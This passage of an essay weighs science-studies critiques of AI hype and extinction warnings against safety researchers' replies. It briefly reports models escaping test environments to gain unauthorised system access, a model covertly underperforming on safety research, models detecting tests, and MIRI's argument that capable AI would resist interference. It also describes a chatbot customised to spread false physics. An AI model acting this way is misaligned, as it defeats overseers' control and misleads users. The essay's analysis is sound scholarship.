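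The historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a related charge in a 2021 post, *You're Doing It Wrong* (discussed in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*). Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's claims about a technology but presents as harmful what the industry presents as good. Suppose a company announces that its software can replace most teachers. A critic who warns of mass unemployment among teachers, without asking whether the software can teach, helps advertise the software.

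In 2024 Vinsel extended the complaint to how researchers choose their subjects. According to *Start Where the Pain Is*, published by Critical Studies of Education & Technology, he objected that scholars who say they care about harm often study fashionable technologies that few people use yet and neglect those that are hurting people now. The objection is now weaker for chatbots, which are in everyday use, but it still applies to AGI.

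Vinsel's charge of criti-hype holds only if the industry's claim is exaggerated. If the software can replace most teachers, a critic who repeats the company's claim as a warning is right. One therefore has to find out what the technology can do before calling a warning criti-hype.

### From explaining a belief to refuting it

A belief that spreads by serving someone's interests isn't necessarily false. The symmetry principle rules out that inference because it requires the same kinds of explanation for true and false beliefs. An executive who stands to gain from AGI would want people to expect it whether or not it was coming.

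Most of the STS authors don't treat calling a prediction hype as a refutation. Barkett writes, "The point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong", and asks instead for wider public deliberation about the future. Jasanoff's questions about who benefits and Suchman's about the word "AI" don't depend on any forecast being false. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) do dispute influential commentators' claims, including those that equate human and artificial intelligence, but they examine the technical side of these claims as well as the political interests the claims support.

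Belsunces Gonçalves comes closest to inferring that predictions about AGI are false because they are hype. The paper calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and adds that investment, desire, fear and greed sustain it. It also cites several sceptical researchers, so its case does not rest on motives alone. Yet elsewhere Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI's feasibility is seriously disputed, and the paper's account of venture capital does not settle that dispute. The paper also treats ChatGPT's success mainly as adding to the hype, although that success was also evidence that larger models worked better, as OpenAI's researchers had said they would.

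Looser versions are common in public argument. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a scandal that the "Singularity", a 1990s idea of runaway machine intelligence, still shapes debate, and describes the idea as a mythology that many of AI's funders believed. An idea's age and its popularity with investors are not evidence against it. In *The ugly pathologisation of ‘AI boosters’*, Carrigan objects to a blunter case, in which the writer Audrey Watters compared AI enthusiasts to addicts or cultists and saw no point in arguing with them. Watters may have been right that they would not listen, but that is not evidence that they are wrong about AI.

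Critics have interests too. Researchers in hype studies, a field that held its first conference in Barcelona in September 2025, benefit if people think hype is important. If showing that people benefit from a belief were enough to refute it, the critics' beliefs would be refuted too.

A speaker's motives affect how much a prediction is worth as evidence. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 and then hears an executive predict it. If the executive would have predicted it whatever the facts, the investor has learned nothing and should stay at 30 per cent. If the executive would certainly predict AGI when it was coming, and would do so two times in three when it was not, the investor should go up to about 39 per cent. The figure should fall only if executives are more likely to predict AGI when it is not coming. Journalists and investors also pay more attention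 to dramatic forecasts, so the well-known ones are probably too early on average. This is a reason to expect AGI somewhat later than the best-known forecasters do, but not to rule it out.

Recent progress on a difficult AI test counts against part of the deep hype account. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that belief in AGI often shapes investment and policy "without delivering tangible progress". *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of difficult questions from many academic fields and reported a best score of 8 per cent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2 per cent on the same test for a model that could use tools. The tools may account for some of the difference, but an increase this large is tangible progress. It doesn't show that AGI has arrived, because answering exam questions is only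 a small part of what people do with their minds.

Some of the industry's numbers have been less reliable. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent rate of sales over a full year, had reached $70 billion. Axios (October 2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the true figure was about $50 billion. According to its sources, the higher number counted sales through partners in full, a method that Anthropic also uses. The sales were real, but the reported figure made OpenAI's business look 40 per cent larger than the company's usual method would have shown. Distrust of the company's motives was a good reason to ask how the total had been calculated, but knowing that it was too high still required the accounts.

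## What does STS say about extinction risk from AI, and how do safety researchers reply?

Some of the best-known predictions about AGI are warnings. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most people who study such risks from AI work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm.

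STS researchers and critics close to them make four separate claims about warnings of extinction from AI: that the warnings carry political views, distract from present harms, serve AI companies and a closed community, and overlook the nearer danger that people will trust machines too much. Safety researchers have mostly replied to the wider public criticism that talk of extinction is hype, rather than to STS by name.

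### The politics in stories about risk

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos about AI, each chosen to represent one group. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, represents people worried about extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical AI scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as bias and surveillance. Oldenburg and Papyshev read each text as a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of the future with institutions behind it, and compare them on four dimensions.

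| Dimension | MIRI (2025) | Andreessen (2023) | DAIR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity | Technology brings growth and abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, who can also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI laboratories are not taking the danger seriously | Markets and entrepreneurs benefit everyone, and regulators get in the way | Communities share in leading research and receive pay for taking part |
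| Role of science and technology | AI takes over research and outpaces human understanding | More technology can solve any material problem | The value of research depends on who does it and for whom |
| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe follows unless governments create an international "off switch" | Prosperity follows if governments leave markets alone | Inequality deepens unless communities resist |

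The manifestos would give power to different people: governments acting together, entrepreneurs, or the communities that technology affects. This difference matters because someone could accept MIRI's forecast and still reject its remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev followed the symmetry principle by including the critics, whose view of AI is also political.

They concluded that all three manifestos are deterministic, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its programme. This seems unfair to MIRI and DAIR. A doctor who warns that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't denying that the patient has a choice. The stronger criticism is that each manifesto treats its own programme as the only way to change the future it predicts.

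One text is also weak evidence about a whole group. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI takeover, but the interviewer heard more opposition to such views than expected.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, treated the amount of computing as a measure of danger by setting a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for regulating a model. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers.

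Some STS critics recommend that governments judge AI by its observable outcomes and pay less attention to speculative scenarios. This works for a program that sorts job applications, because officials can find and correct its mistakes, but it works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to correct anything. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes an argument that applies here, although it was written in reply to an editorial in *Nature* and not to STS. It argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't establish how probable extinction is, but it means critics have to argue that the probability is very low, not just that the scenario is speculative.

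### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Belsunces Gonçalves calls extinction scenarios "wishful worries", a term for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems, and argues that they draw attention and resources away from biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't test this theory. The 2023 *Nature* editorial had made much the same complaint.

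Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did test this claim, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They are political scientists and were responding to the wider criticism, including the editorial, rather than to STS. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

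Participants in each experiment, except for a control group, read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and a third only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

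The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
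|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the other changes, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after the correction. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Together, these results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the short term.

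The experiments can't show what happens to funding or legislation. A participant could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a funder who spends a million dollars on one cannot spend it on the other, and a parliament has limited time. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is sensible advice about what to discuss, but funders still have to choose how to divide a budget.

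There is some evidence of a trade-off in charitable funding. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) examines effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation. Many of its organisations have shifted their focus from global poverty to AI risk. One researcher told Taillandier and her colleagues that counting the welfare of vast future populations had weighed against spending on malaria and deworming. Concern about AI may well have displaced work on global health, then, but the critics' claim is about present harms from AI. To test that claim, researchers would have to trace whether funders and legislators who took up extinction risk then did less about bias or surveillance.

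Warnings about extinction may also have influenced the public less than the critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote in November 2025, before the widely read warnings of September 2026, so this finding may be out of date.

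### Who gains from the warnings?

The AI Now Institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. A machine that could destroy humanity would have to be extremely powerful, so warning about it can attract investors or persuade a government that it must build the machine before China does. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the warnings also let executives present themselves as guardians of the future. Worldcoin, one of Sam Altman's ventures, offers to verify people's identities in a world full of AI, so Altman profits from a remedy for problems that OpenAI may help to create.

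In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community, which is behind many of the warnings about extinction. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed worked with her co-authors, members of the community have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, and so continue to influence the global debate.

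As with hype, such a history doesn't refute what the members believe, but it does affect how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Ten people who reach the same forecast after reading the same forum provide much weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts. Taillandier and colleagues give an example. Holden Karnofsky, who later ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011, partly because few people qualified to judge its mission endorsed it. In 2015 the foundation made AI risk a priority after informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm about global catastrophes. Karnofsky had come to think that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023.

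Still, "closed" is too strong. Taillandier and colleagues found that effective altruists disagreed about whether AI safety deserved priority, and one Oxford researcher hoped it was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". (Longtermists give great weight to the welfare of future generations.) Some people who write about safety professionally accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers may have given up some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem.

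The charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies fits some speakers much better than others. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction, and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was answering the general suspicion of hype, not STS. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post on X soon had more than 115 million views.

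Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good but imperfect evidence that he was sincere, because he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and would still gain if warnings raised the value of the whole industry. His sincerity also doesn't show that he was right, or that he formed his views independently of the community Ahmed describes.

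Fortune (2026) reported that two employees who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would hardly want investors to hear that it can't control its product, even if it might like them to think the product is powerful.

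Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. The companies would lose employees if staff followed this advice, so it is hard to explain as promotion for them. Bengio had also worked for years on AI ethics and immediate harms, and he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was a false one.

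### Trusting machines too much

In his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*, Harry Collins argued that the pressing danger was people deferring to computers that were not clever enough, which he called "the Surrender", rather than computers becoming too clever. On his account of socialisation, machines that have not lived among people misjudge social situations. If users assume that the machine is right, they may stop noticing its mistakes.

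In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues tried to show how easily this could happen. Collins conceived the project and wrote the first draft, so the study is a further argument from him rather than an independent test. Two co-authors, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, are physicists at Cardiff University. They chose papers on gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, from viXra, an online archive of work outside the scientific mainstream.

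The team made one customised version of ChatGPT for each topic by uploading ten of these papers, without retraining the model. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead users back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest took a few hours more.

Both physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 and the customised version between 0 and 2. When asked whether the LIGO detectors had found gravitational waves, the customised version answered that the signals were real but were not the ripples in spacetime that physicists believe them to be. Its answers were fluent, and the non-physicist authors could not tell that they were wrong.

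This shows that someone with little technical skill can produce a convincing source of false science. Collins and colleagues call such tampering "malignment", and point out that the methods developers use to keep racist material out of a model's answers could also insert false material. But they didn't test whether ordinary readers would believe the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether machines lack social understanding, since the model was following instructions, and a hired actor with the same script could have misled people too. The ordinary version's answers were fairly reliable.

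Another of their trials is closer to Collins's original worry. They asked several LLMs to write up a supposed LIGO discovery of a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the write-ups pointed this out. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected such a system because its frequency would be too low. A scientist who relied on these models could have submitted a paper containing these errors to a journal.

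Recent incidents suggest that clever machines are dangerous too. PBS reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Neither company was responding to Collins, but it is hard to describe such a model simply as too stupid to trust. The two dangers can also make each other worse, because people who defer to a machine are less likely to notice when it pursues the wrong aim.

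### The argument for taking extinction seriously

MIRI notes that AI companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. It argues that if developers can't reliably control which goals a system acquires, some of those goals may conflict with human welfare. A system much more capable than people would then have reason to gather resources and resist interference, and might succeed. Whether each of these steps is true doesn't depend on who states it or who paid for the research. A critic can reply that developers will learn to control the goals, or that no system will become capable enough, but either reply needs evidence about machines.

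Safety researchers can now cite measured failures as well as thought experiments. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Coxon told Axios that models also detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

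These findings support the step about control but give much less support to the final step, because a model that does poor work or breaks into a computer system is still far from being able to overpower humanity. The case that today's failures could lead to extinction depends on further argument, and informed people disagree most about this part.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

An STS researcher could answer that measurements don't remove the politics, because somebody has to choose what to measure. The AI Now Institute calls the usual measures of progress towards AGI largely "narrow, vague, and self-serving", and the same complaint could be made about safety tests. For example, OpenAI investigated its own model and chose what to publish. Companies usually have reasons to hide faults, so their admissions deserve more trust than their boasts, but outsiders can't tell what the companies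 have left out.

The definition of failure matters even when the tester is honest. Safety researchers often look for behaviour that departs from what a developer intended. Suppose a landlord uses a program to reject tenants who have ever complained about repairs. The program does what its designer wanted, so a test for misalignment would find nothing wrong, even though the program harms the tenants it rejects. DAIR's answer is to involve affected communities when researchers first define the problem. This is harder to do for extinction, which would affect everyone.

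Several researchers have tried to bring the two approaches together. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real accidents and found that the technical vocabulary of AI safety described only part of what had gone wrong. They argued that researchers must also study the people and organisations around a system. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson accepted that technical work was necessary, but argued that technologists should not decide alone which risks and harms count.

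Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Work on bias would then count as safety research as much as work on superintelligence. In *AI safety for everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that much safety work already addresses practical problems in current systems. They warned that equating safety with existential risk could drive away people who care about safety but doubt the predictions of extinction.

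Coxon's resignation suggests that both fields could study how competition affects safety oversight. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that companies under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process". A technical test can measure how often a monitoring program catches a misbehaving model, but someone would have to watch engineers at work, as Suchman watched people at the photocopier, to find out whether they ignore the program's alarms when they are tired in the week before a release.
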